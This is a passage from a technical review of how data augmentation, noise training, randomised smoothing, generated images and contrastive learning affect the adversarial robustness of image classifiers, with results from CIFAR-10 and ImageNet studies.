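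A finer grid should have made the idealised learner perfect against most budgets, as the Pythagoras calculation shows, but the paper reports no notable improvement for real networks at high codimension. The networks were probably making mistakes inside the balls as well.

### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

The third result makes no assumption about the learner. It starts from the mistakes that a trained classifier actually makes on noisy images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, take an image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and let $p$ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If $p$ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

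$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

which has the same form as the bound for the two spheres. It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among all error sets that catch a given share of the noise, the one that stays farthest from the rest is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Any other shape brings errors closer to the typical copy.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the distance from a typical noisy copy to the nearest error is 0.23. The noise has a length of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, so even if a classifier withstands 99% of random changes of that length, a change less than a twentieth as long can still cause an error on a typical noisy copy. Increasing the typical distance to 0.5 at the same noise level would require an error rate below one in 3.5 million.

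Noise training doesn't come close to such rates. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, and it correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Since accuracy on the noisy training images was already almost perfect, more noisy copies of the same photographs would probably not have closed that gap, but new photographs might have.

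The theorem is about noisy copies of an image, but an attacker usually starts from the clean image. In principle, the errors could all lie among the noisy copies, far from the clean image. If the boundary is flat, however, the same formula gives the exact distance from the clean image to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues checked this on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks by measuring the noise level at which 1% of copies are misclassified and searching for the nearest error with PGD. For most images, the distance to the nearest error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from the prediction most, with errors farther away than predicted.

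Their example of a panda photograph shows how loose the prediction can be for a single image. With noise of $\sigma = 0.08$, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle, which predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of about 0.25. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.19, but an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. Conversely, an adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small perturbations without getting any better at classifying noisy digits. So a low error rate in noise is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for robustness around clean images.

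### What training does with the noise

The first two arguments leave out how training uses its examples. A linear model trained with squared error shows what is missing. If $z$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, the average loss on noisy copies of an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+z) - y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x - y)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2 .$$

Noise therefore acts, on average, as a penalty on the size of every weight. Bishop established this link in 1995, as Rajput and colleagues note. The leftover weights off the manifold don't affect the first term, but the second term shrinks them in all 3,052 off-manifold directions at once. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.1, each training step reduces such a weight by 0.2% on average, and after about 1,150 steps a tenth of it remains.

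This works even if no noisy copy points in the harmful direction, because each copy has a small component in every direction, and the model learns from all the copies together that none of these components should affect its answer. The learner in the margin theorem can ignore this evidence and return the worst boundary that fits the data, but gradient descent does not search for that one. A neural network isn't linear, so the penalty describes it only roughly, and only over distances where its scores are close to linear.

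Ordinary training runs use far fewer noisy copies than the theory requires. For respectful classifiers, Rajput and colleagues construct datasets that need more than $d+1$ noisy copies per training image before any margin is guaranteed. For 50,000 images of CIFAR-10's size, that would be over 150 million copies. Ford and colleagues trained a network on 200 noisy versions of each image, one per pass, and its robustness to small attacks still improved moderately. The theorems are best read as showing that augmentation comes with no guarantee, not that it must fail, so how much it helps on photographs has to be measured by experiment.

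### Randomised smoothing

Noise can provide a guarantee if the classifier also uses it at test time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with a network trained on noisy images and build a second classifier from it. To classify an image, the second classifier adds many different samples of Gaussian noise, runs each noisy copy through the network, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the network gives the top class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Then no perturbation with an L2 length below

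$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the smoothed answer. The theorem holds for any network, and the number of dimensions doesn't appear in it.

In the proof, the network that would be easiest to fool given these probabilities again has a flat boundary. The geometry that limited the plain network's robustness now guarantees some robustness for the smoothed classifier. If a network errs on 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical noisy copy is at most 0.23 from an error. The same 0.23 is the shortest perturbation that could change the smoothed classifier's answer on the clean image. The network still has errors nearby, but they make up too small a share of the noisy copies to change the majority vote.

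Smoothing still depends on augmentation. Noisy images hardly overlap with clean ones, so there is no reason to expect a network trained only on clean images to classify noisy ones correctly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for three smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 with an L1 budget of 0.5, meaning that the absolute changes to the pixel values add up to at most 0.5. Without noise in training, the methods certified between 10% and 13% of images, about what guessing would get. With noise in training, they certified between 56% and 70%.

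The guarantee takes a lot of computation because nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if the network classifies all 100,000 copies the same way, the certified radius is only about $3.8\sigma$. Predictions without a certificate need far fewer copies, but the classifier abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker can make it close.

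More noise certifies larger radii but makes images harder to recognise, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) lists several results suggesting that this trade-off is inherent. Higher resolution need not make the trade-off much worse. An image with four times as many pixels along each side can tolerate about four times as much noise, since averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. The certified radius can then also grow fourfold, as does the L2 length of a fixed change per pixel.

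Later versions use a diffusion model to remove most of the noise before the image reaches the network. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest results of this kind. The table shows the share of ImageNet test images that each method classified correctly with a certificate. The newer method uses a much larger network, and its figures come from only 100 images.

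| L2 budget | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

These budgets are small for images of this size. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker who changes all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture equally can move each one by only about a third of a brightness step, whereas the usual L-infinity budgets allow several steps.

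Part of the improvement came from choosing the noise deliberately rather than at random. An earlier method trained the classifier on denoised images so that it would get used to the denoiser's mistakes. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead searched for noise that led to the most damaging mistakes and trained on that. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a budget of 0.5 rose from 57.0% to 62.8%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 79.0% to 75.2%.

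## Augmentation tested on image classifiers

On photographs, the value of augmentation depends on whether it is combined with adversarial training, which searches for harmful perturbations and trains on them. Adding crops, flips and blended images to ordinary training leaves robust accuracy at about zero at the standard budget. Adding random crops to adversarial training raises robust accuracy by 11 percentage points, and adding millions of generated images raises it further. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

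### Augmentation in ordinary training

Flips, crops and small rotations produce plausible photographs, while several newer methods make images that no camera would produce. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and Manifold Mixup does the same with their features inside the network. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels by area, while Cutout blanks out a square. AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of one image.

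Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, trained ResNet-18 networks with crops, Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and RICAP, which stitches together crops from different images. Accuracy on clean images rose from 88% to between 92% and 96%. Under strong attacks, all of these networks had 0% accuracy.

Earlier papers had credited Mixup, Manifold Mixup and CutMix with improving robustness, based on tests with PGD or with a one-step attack. A one-step attack computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and uses the whole budget in that direction. If the loss is curved along that direction, the step can miss errors that a longer search would find. For example, the ordinary ResNet-18 in Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas's tests kept most of its accuracy under a one-step attack, at a budget where PGD usually removes nearly all of it. An augmentation that changes the curvature of the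 loss near an image can therefore seem to protect against a one-step attack while all the nearby errors remain.

Gaussian noise does a little better, since it moderately improved robustness to small attacks in Ford and colleagues' tests.

#### Fewer harmful perturbations, but never none

A defence that removed 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image would still have a robust accuracy of 0%, because the attacker needs only one. Olivier and Raj therefore measure how sparse these perturbations are. For L2 attacks, they pick a random direction, allow only perturbations within some angle of it, and find the smallest angle at which the attack succeeds. They average this angle over 100 directions. A larger average means that harmful perturbations are sparser.

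The average angle was 0.180 radians without augmentation, 0.225 with crops and 0.272 with RICAP. Adversarially trained networks reached 0.5 to 0.6 on the images that were still vulnerable. Most augmentations also made L-infinity perturbations sparser, but CutMix made them slightly denser. Mixup applied to every image lowered the L2 angle to 0.157, although the paper names only CutMix as an exception.

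These differences in angle imply much larger differences in how rare harmful perturbations are. If the decision boundary near an image is flat, the sine of the angle is the distance to the boundary divided by the perturbation budget. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the boundary would be about 0.09 away without augmentation and 0.13 away with RICAP. In 3,072 dimensions, RICAP would reduce the share of random perturbations that cross the boundary from about one in $10^{23}$ to one in $10^{51}$, but an attacker who follows the gradient would still find one every time.

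### Two assumptions about augmentation

Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two hypotheses from earlier work. The first was that the newer augmentations increase robustness, though earlier papers had tested them only in combination with classical augmentations such as flips and crops. The second was that the fraction of training images augmented makes little difference.

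They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The augmentation methods were Mixup, Manifold Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and, on CIFAR-10 only, images from a diffusion model. They tested each method alone and combined with crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, at ten augmentation probabilities from 0.1 to 1, and averaged three runs per setting.

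The attack was PGD with 100 steps. The main results use budgets of 1/255 in L-infinity and 0.1 in L2, chosen to be just large enough to show differences between the methods. At 8/255, the attack fooled every CIFAR-10 network on at least about 99.7% of images.

They rejected both hypotheses. Used alone, Mixup, Manifold Mixup and CutMix made networks clearly less robust than no augmentation, and robustness fell further as the fraction of augmented images grew. Cutout reduced robustness slightly, and generated images made little difference. CutMix and Manifold Mixup improved accuracy on clean images while reducing robustness, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness here.

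Classical augmentation alone gave a large gain in robustness, and the newer methods seem to have added nothing to it. In Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues' summary of their results, combining classical augmentation with Cutout gave about the same gain as classical augmentation alone, and combining it with any of the other four newer methods gave a smaller one. They nevertheless conclude that the newer methods help, but only in combination with classical augmentation.

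The gain from classical augmentation may be limited to tiny perturbations. Most of the successful attacks that Crawford and colleagues found at 1/255 were bugs of a single network, which random flips and crops usually undo. Training on flips and crops probably removes some of these bugs, but it would help much less at 8/255, where they found almost none.

#### Measuring roughness and closeness to non-robust features

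Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also proposed two measures to explain these results. The first, decision-function roughness, is the share of random points at a fixed distance $\epsilon$ from an image that the network classifies differently from the image itself:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)\neq f(y_{ij})\right], \qquad \|y_{ij}-x_i\| = \epsilon .$$

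Here $x_1,\dots,x_s$ are the test images and $y_{i1},\dots,y_{in}$ are the random points around image $x_i$. Roughness correlated strongly with vulnerability, and they take this as a sign that rough decision boundaries are a key factor in vulnerability. But a flat boundary would produce the same correlation. Random steps hardly move an image towards a flat boundary, so the measure mostly counts images that are already very close to it, and a network with many images near its boundary is easier to attack whatever the boundary's shape.

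The second measure uses the datasets of robust and non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues built. For each of 10,000 augmented images, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found the nearest neighbour among the other augmented images and 10,000 images from each of those two datasets. They measured distance using features from a separate pretrained network, after reducing those features to 100 dimensions. The table shows the share of augmented images whose nearest neighbour came from each set, and how each method affected robustness when used alone.

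| Augmentation | Another augmented image | Non-robust set | Robust set | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 77.8% | 13.4% | 8.8% | large gain |
| Cutout | 61.8% | 28.2% | 10.0% | small loss |
| Generated images | 43.4% | 38.8% | 17.7% | little change |
| Mixup | 27.5% | 52.8% | 19.7% | large loss |
| CutMix | 16.2% | 53.7% | 30.1% | large loss |

They infer that augmentations that lead to vulnerable networks produce images close to non-robust features. But CutMix images are also the closest to the robust features, so the ranking may only reflect how little the augmented images resemble one another. Generated images also don't fit the inference, since they are closer to the non-robust set than Cutout images are but harm robustness less. Neither measure tests whether an augmented image lies on the data manifold.

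### Robust overfitting

Augmentation matters much more in adversarial training, because adversarial training overfits badly. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked a network's robust error during training. The error on test images fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. The network learns to resist perturbations of its 50,000 training images, but much of that resistance doesn't carry over to new images, an effect called robust overfitting.

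The usual remedy for overfitting in adversarial training is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that is most robust on held-out images. Rice and colleagues found that Cutout and Mixup slowed the overfitting but gave no better robust accuracy than early stopping with ordinary random crops.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found a way to make augmentation useful here. Alongside the network's weights $\theta$, they kept a running average, which they updated after each training step and used for testing:

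$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta .$$

The table gives robust accuracy for a WideResNet-28-10, a network with 36 million weights. "Pad and crop" means adding a four-pixel border and cutting out a random window of the original size.

| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Pad and crop | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

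Shifting the images by a few pixels adds 11.4 points of robust accuracy, although cropping in ordinary training left it at zero. CutMix without averaging does slightly worse than plain cropping, which explains why earlier researchers dismissed it.

#### Why averaging makes CutMix useful

Averaging the weights from different moments in training works roughly like averaging the predictions of several networks, which helps most when the networks are equally good but make different mistakes. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level late in training instead of falling. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from one such run on 10,000 images. The snapshots made almost the same total number of errors, but each made on average 888 errors that neither of the other two made.

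With pad and crop, the later snapshots are worse, so a long average includes too many bad ones. The best $\tau$ was 0.9925, which averages over roughly the last 130 training steps. With CutMix, longer averages kept improving the result.

Rebuffi and colleagues also found that CutMix worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. Mixup worked best when the blend stayed close to one of the original images, and even then it improved on pad-and-crop by less than a point. They suggest an augmentation for adversarial training has to preserve fine local detail. CutMix leaves the detail within each patch intact, while Mixup superimposes the edges and textures of two images.

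The benefit of augmentation also depends on the size of the network. CutMix raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 50.52% to 52.28% but cut its clean accuracy by 2.6 points. In a network with 267 million weights, it improved both, and robust accuracy reached 60.07%. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) used a much smaller ResNet-20 and found that Mixup, Cutout and CutMix all lowered accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

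#### Diversity and hardness

AutoAugment, a learned set of colour and shape changes, works well in ordinary training but can reduce robustness when used in adversarial training. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) adversarially trained one ResNet-18 with pad, crop and flip, and another with AutoAugment as well. Adding AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy from 50.00% to 48.11% on ordinary test images, but raised it from 37.07% to 43.22% on test images that had also been through AutoAugment. The network trained with AutoAugment had learned to resist attacks on the kind of image it trained on, and part of that resistance did not transfer to plain photographs.

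Addepalli and colleagues argue that the attack makes this mismatch worse. A recoloured cat and a plain cat may have similar features, but the attack works on pixels, so the perturbations of the two images can differ a lot. Addepalli and colleagues therefore use separate batch-normalisation layers for strongly altered images, much as Xie and colleagues did for attacked images, and train the network to give similar answers for differently altered versions of the same picture. A WideResNet-34-10 trained this way reaches 57.81% robust accuracy, close to the 58.09% that Rebuffi and colleagues got from CutMix and averaging with the same architecture.

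Li and Spratling (2023) attribute the mixed results of augmentation to its diversity and its hardness (how difficult the altered images are to fit). According to the summary in *AROID* (2023), both reduce robust overfitting, but robustness falls once the images are too hard for the network to fit. Li and Spratling's method, IDBH, combines shifted crops, changes of colour and shape, and random erasing. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) also found that IDBH improves robustness.

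*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) gives some support to the case for diverse augmentation. It used a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes. Of the alterations tested, only a change of contrast improved robustness when used alone. A random mixture of all of them also helped, even though three were clearly harmful by themselves.

### Generated images

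Cropping and pasting only rearrange the training photographs, while a diffusion model can produce new ones. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the work by Rebuffi and colleagues, combined augmentation with generated images and reached 64.20% robust accuracy. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a better generator and tested how many images were needed. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so only the variety of images changed. The table gives robust accuracy at the best point in training and at the end.

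| Generated images | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears with half a million generated images. Beyond that, the network's size and the length of training limit further gains. A larger network trained for longer on 50 million images reached 70.69% robust accuracy.

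The generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, so its contribution must come from how it fills in the space between them. Better generators helped more. A million crude images, made with five denoising steps, gave 57.78%, which was still better than using no generated images, while images made with twenty steps gave 63.35%.

With a million generated images in the training set, augmentation beyond padding, cropping and flipping stopped helping. Pad, crop and flip gave 63.35%, IDBH 63.24% and CutMix 62.81%. Repeated runs varied by about 0.12 points, so IDBH made no measurable difference and CutMix did slightly worse. This is what one would expect if augmentation mainly compensates for a shortage of images.

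#### Scaling laws and a ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks of eight sizes on generated datasets of different sizes and qualities. They then fitted the loss to a formula of the kind that researchers use for language models:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E ,$$

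where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, while $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the images. The fit suggested that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large and datasets that were too small. Following its recommendations, they trained a network on 500 million images and reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images.

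That network ranks first among the downloadable CIFAR-10 models on *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), where the newest entries date from 2024. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack and adds the results of stronger adaptive attacks where it has them. It excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation at test time, because these often only make gradients harder to follow. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that adversarial training consistently improved when the classifier was also trained to align its features with those inside a diffusion model, so diffusion models can do more than supply images.

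The term $E$ remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it limits robust accuracy to about 90%, even with perfect generated images. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ operations, up to a hundred million times as much computation as all their experiments together. This long extrapolation is fragile, and it describes one family of networks trained with one method, so a better training method could have a different limit.

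#### Attacks that change the true label

To investigate what might cause the ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of these four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of that class.

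These 727 images are not true adversarial examples, because the original label no longer fits them. Without them, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. A budget of 8/255 therefore does not always preserve the correct label, at least when the network under attack is already robust.

If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people got more than a tenth of the 2,629 images wrong before the attack, so some of their errors come from small, blurry photographs. The sample was also tiny, and everyone in it worked on the study.

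The deceptive images still fit the off-manifold account well. An attack on an ordinary network leaves a picture of a horse looking like the same horse. Attacks this subtle often fail on a robust network, and some of those that succeed change the picture so much that people also see another animal. These attacks have probably moved the image much of the way towards the natural images of the other class, though nobody measured its distance from the manifold.

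### More of the manifold, and a constraint off it

The experiments with generated images separate the effect of extra data from the effect of searching for harmful perturbations. When Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues used a large stock of generated images in ordinary training, robust accuracy at 8/255 stayed below about 0.3%. In adversarial training, which includes the search, a million generated images added nine points. As in Stutz and colleagues' experiments, a network learns about the manifold from more images of the natural kind, but not about the directions off it. The search constrains the network off the manifold, but only around the training images, so augmentation and generated images help by adding more images to search around.

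The search has to leave the manifold to protect against pixel attacks. Xiao and colleagues' training against attacks on latent codes gave almost no protection against PGD. *AugMax* (2021) also searches for harmful inputs, by choosing the mixture of augmentations that most raises the loss. It can reach only images that such mixtures produce, so it probably gives little protection against pixel attacks.

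Adversarial training on small pixel perturbations doesn't make a network robust to every natural change. In a RobustBench example with 1,000 images under heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

Some augmentations don't fit this division neatly. A CutMix image of half a cat and half a lorry is not a natural photograph, but each patch comes from one, so a network that relies on local detail may treat the image as natural. Gaussian noise moves images off the manifold and constrains the network there without any search, but it spreads that constraint evenly over all directions.

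## Augmentation and encoders trained without labels

A classifier learns from labels as well as from altered images, so it is hard to tell how much of its behaviour comes from augmentation. Contrastive learning removes most of this difficulty because it trains an encoder without labels, mainly by making altered copies of the same image have similar features. These encoders are about as fragile under attack as encoders trained with labels, and often more so, unless their training also includes attacks. If augmentation protected features against attacks, they should be unusually robust.

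### How contrastive learning works

A training step starts with a batch of images. The trainer makes two altered copies of each, usually by cropping, resizing and changing the colours, and the encoder $f$ turns every copy into a feature vector of length 1. For a copy $x$, the other copy of the same image is its positive partner $x^+$, and the copies of other images are its negatives $x_1^-,\dots,x_N^-$. The loss is

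$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(x,x_i^-)/\tau}} ,$$

where $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to it. Lowering the loss pulls the two copies together and pushes other images away. Afterwards, the user typically freezes the encoder and trains a small classifier on its features, this time with labels.

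The loss can be very low even when the features of the two copies don't agree exactly. Suppose there are 255 negatives at right angles to $x$, and $\tau$ is 0.1. If the two copies are also at right angles to each other, the loss is 5.5. At a cosine of 0.9 the loss is 0.03, although the features are still 26 degrees apart, and perfect agreement would reduce the loss by only 0.02. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) also notes that the loss encourages agreement gently but does not ensure it.

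### Directions that augmentation leaves free

Even perfect agreement between altered copies would put no limit on what an attacker can do. For a small change $\delta$ to an image, the features change by about $J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of slopes of every feature with respect to every pixel value. If augmentation produces changes with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the average squared change in the features is

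$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(J\Sigma J^\top), \qquad\text{whereas}\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\leq\epsilon}\|J\delta\| = \epsilon\, s_{\max}(J)$$

is the largest change that an attacker can cause. Here $s_{\max}(J)$ is the greatest factor by which $J$ stretches any direction.

The average depends only on the directions that augmentation uses. A random crop has four continuous settings (two for position, one for size and one for shape), and colour changes have four more (brightness, contrast, saturation and hue), so small changes to these settings can move a CIFAR-10 image in at most eight of its 3,072 directions. To first order, the slopes in the other 3,064 directions do not affect whether the copies agree.

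Suppose an encoder multiplies changes in those eight directions by 0.01 and changes in one other direction by 10. An alteration of length 5 within the eight directions then moves the features by 0.05, while an attack of length 0.5 in the other direction moves them by 5, a hundred times as far.

Augmentation mostly covers directions along the data manifold. *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) shows that training a model to give similar outputs for altered copies of an input approximately penalises its Jacobian along the manifold. *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017) compares such a penalty with one on the whole Jacobian, which would also cover off-manifold directions but takes a lot of computation.

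This argument shows that the loss leaves some slopes unconstrained, but it doesn't prove that those slopes are large, and real crops change an image too much for a linear approximation to be accurate. A network also uses the same weights for every image, so a constraint learned on one image can carry over to others. But pushing images apart works against robustness, because it rewards steep slopes in any direction that helps to distinguish them.

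Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, derive the covariance $J\Sigma J^\top$ and argue that most training objectives, including those that use labels, leave much of the Jacobian weakly constrained. They measured how evenly 26 vision encoders respond to different input directions by computing the participation ratio of each encoder's Jacobian. On noise images, the ratio averaged 30.9 for untrained networks and 18.4 for trained ones, so training concentrates the response in fewer directions. But they were studying whether encoders represent the arrangement of shapes, and they ran no attacks. The ratio also ignores the overall size of the response, which matters just as much to an attacker.

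### Contrastive encoders under attack

In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with almost the same augmentation each time. The supervised contrastive version uses labels to choose which images to pull together, so its loss never pushes apart two images of the same class.

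| Training | No attack | AutoAttack, L-infinity 1/255 | PGD, L2 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ordinary loss | 95.4% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Supervised, contrastive loss | 95.5% | 24.3% | 18.4% |
| Contrastive, no labels | 92.7% | 13.7% | 8.3% |

They blame false negatives. Without labels, the loss pushes two pictures of cats apart just as it would a picture of a cat and one of a lorry, which spreads each class out and brings it closer to its neighbours. The average distance between classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class for the supervised contrastive network, but 1.19 times for the one trained without labels.

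Their ImageNet results fit this explanation. BYOL also trains on agreement between altered copies of an image, but it doesn't push other images (negatives) away. At a budget of 0.25/255, BYOL kept 17.3% accuracy, similar to a supervised network's 16.2%, while SimCLR, which is contrastive, kept 4.4%. These ready-made networks differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that SimCLR's extra fragility comes from the negatives and not from the augmentation. The augmentation didn't give much protection either, since PGD at 1/255 reduced BYOL's accuracy to 1.9%.

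### Feature purification

In a more hopeful theory, augmentation removes useless patterns from what an encoder learns. In *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, Wen and Li (2021) model an image as $x = Mz + \xi$. The list $z$ has only a few nonzero entries, which are the meaningful features, and the matrix $M$ spreads each of them over many pixels. The noise $\xi$ affects every pixel and is much larger in total than the signal.

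Without augmentation, the two copies of an image are identical, including their noise. The noise is the largest and most distinctive part of each image, so the encoder learns to match it, and Wen and Li prove that the noise then overwhelms the signal in the features. Their augmentation puts a random half of the pixels in one copy and the remaining half in the other. The noise in the two halves is independent, but both contain traces of every active feature. A network with one hidden layer then learns the signal and discards nearly all the noise, a process Wen and Li call feature decoupling.

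Wen and Li's main theorems don't cover adversarial attacks. Averaging over many pixels removes random noise, but not a perturbation chosen to add up across those pixels.

In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyse attacks in a similar model. They call a hidden unit purified if it responds to only one feature. When a unit mixes several features, an active one switches the unit on, and an attacker can then exploit the unit's weights for the inactive ones. If $k$ features are active in an image and units mix up to $m$ features, the damage from an attack of size $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon\sqrt{mk}$, compared with $\epsilon\sqrt{k}$ for purified units. Mixing nine features would therefore roughly triple the damage.

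Ordinary contrastive training does not favour purified units, because many mixed networks do equally well on clean data. Adversarial training does, but only through the negative pairs (pairs of different images). In a simulation, raising the average number of features per unit from one to ten increased the loss under attack on negative pairs from 0.83 to 0.99, while the clean loss stayed at 0.74. On pairs from the same image, the loss under attack was 0.0008 throughout. The agreement between views of the same image, which augmentation trains, therefore did not indicate how vulnerable the network was.

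Xing and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 with and without the crops and colour changes that Wen and Li recommend. They then trained a final layer on clean, labelled images and attacked the whole network with PGD at 8/255.

| Contrastive pre-training | Crops and colour changes | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 88.9% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | yes | 89.7% | 0.4% |
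| Adversarial | no | 82.2% | 38.9% |
| Adversarial | yes | 83.1% | 39.3% |

Clean accuracy without augmentation is surprisingly high for contrastive learning, so some other alteration, such as flipping, may have remained. Even so, differences in robustness came almost entirely from adversarial training, not augmentation. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that adversarial training also brings the features of clean and attacked images closer together, and that this benefits robustness most in the deeper layers.

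### How strong the augmentation should be

Adversarial contrastive learning perturbs the altered copies of each image to raise the contrastive loss, then trains the encoder on the perturbed copies. Early versions kept the drastic crops and colour changes of ordinary contrastive learning. Luo and colleagues found that an encoder needs these alterations to learn useful features, but that they also make it less robust.

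One study varied the strength of augmentation from 0, which only flips images, to 1, which adds strong colour changes, greyscale and crops as small as a tenth of the picture. The gap between training and test images, measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, widened as augmentation got stronger. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.62% at full strength and 41.79% at half strength, compared with 46.23% for a supervised network. But weaker augmentation lowered accuracy on clean images, so no fixed strength solved the problem.

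As with AutoAugment in supervised adversarial training, some of the robustness learned on augmented images doesn't carry over to unaugmented ones. Drastic crops can also make images from different classes nearly identical, since small patches of a cat picture and a bird picture can both be solid black. With mild augmentation, any two training images from different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value, so perturbations of up to 8/255 can't turn them into the same image. With full-strength augmentation, the smallest difference is close to zero, and no classifier can be robust on both images in the closest pair.

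The remedy is to start with strong augmentation and weaken it during training. The strength falls by 0.05 every 50 passes through the data, over 1,000 passes, while the loss gives increasing weight to attacked images. This raised robust accuracy from 37.62% to 45.04%. A short final stage, which groups the training images into clusters and trains adversarially with the cluster numbers as labels, raised it to 46.46%. Without the change in loss weights, the final figure was 44.81%, so the augmentation schedule accounts for only part of the gain.

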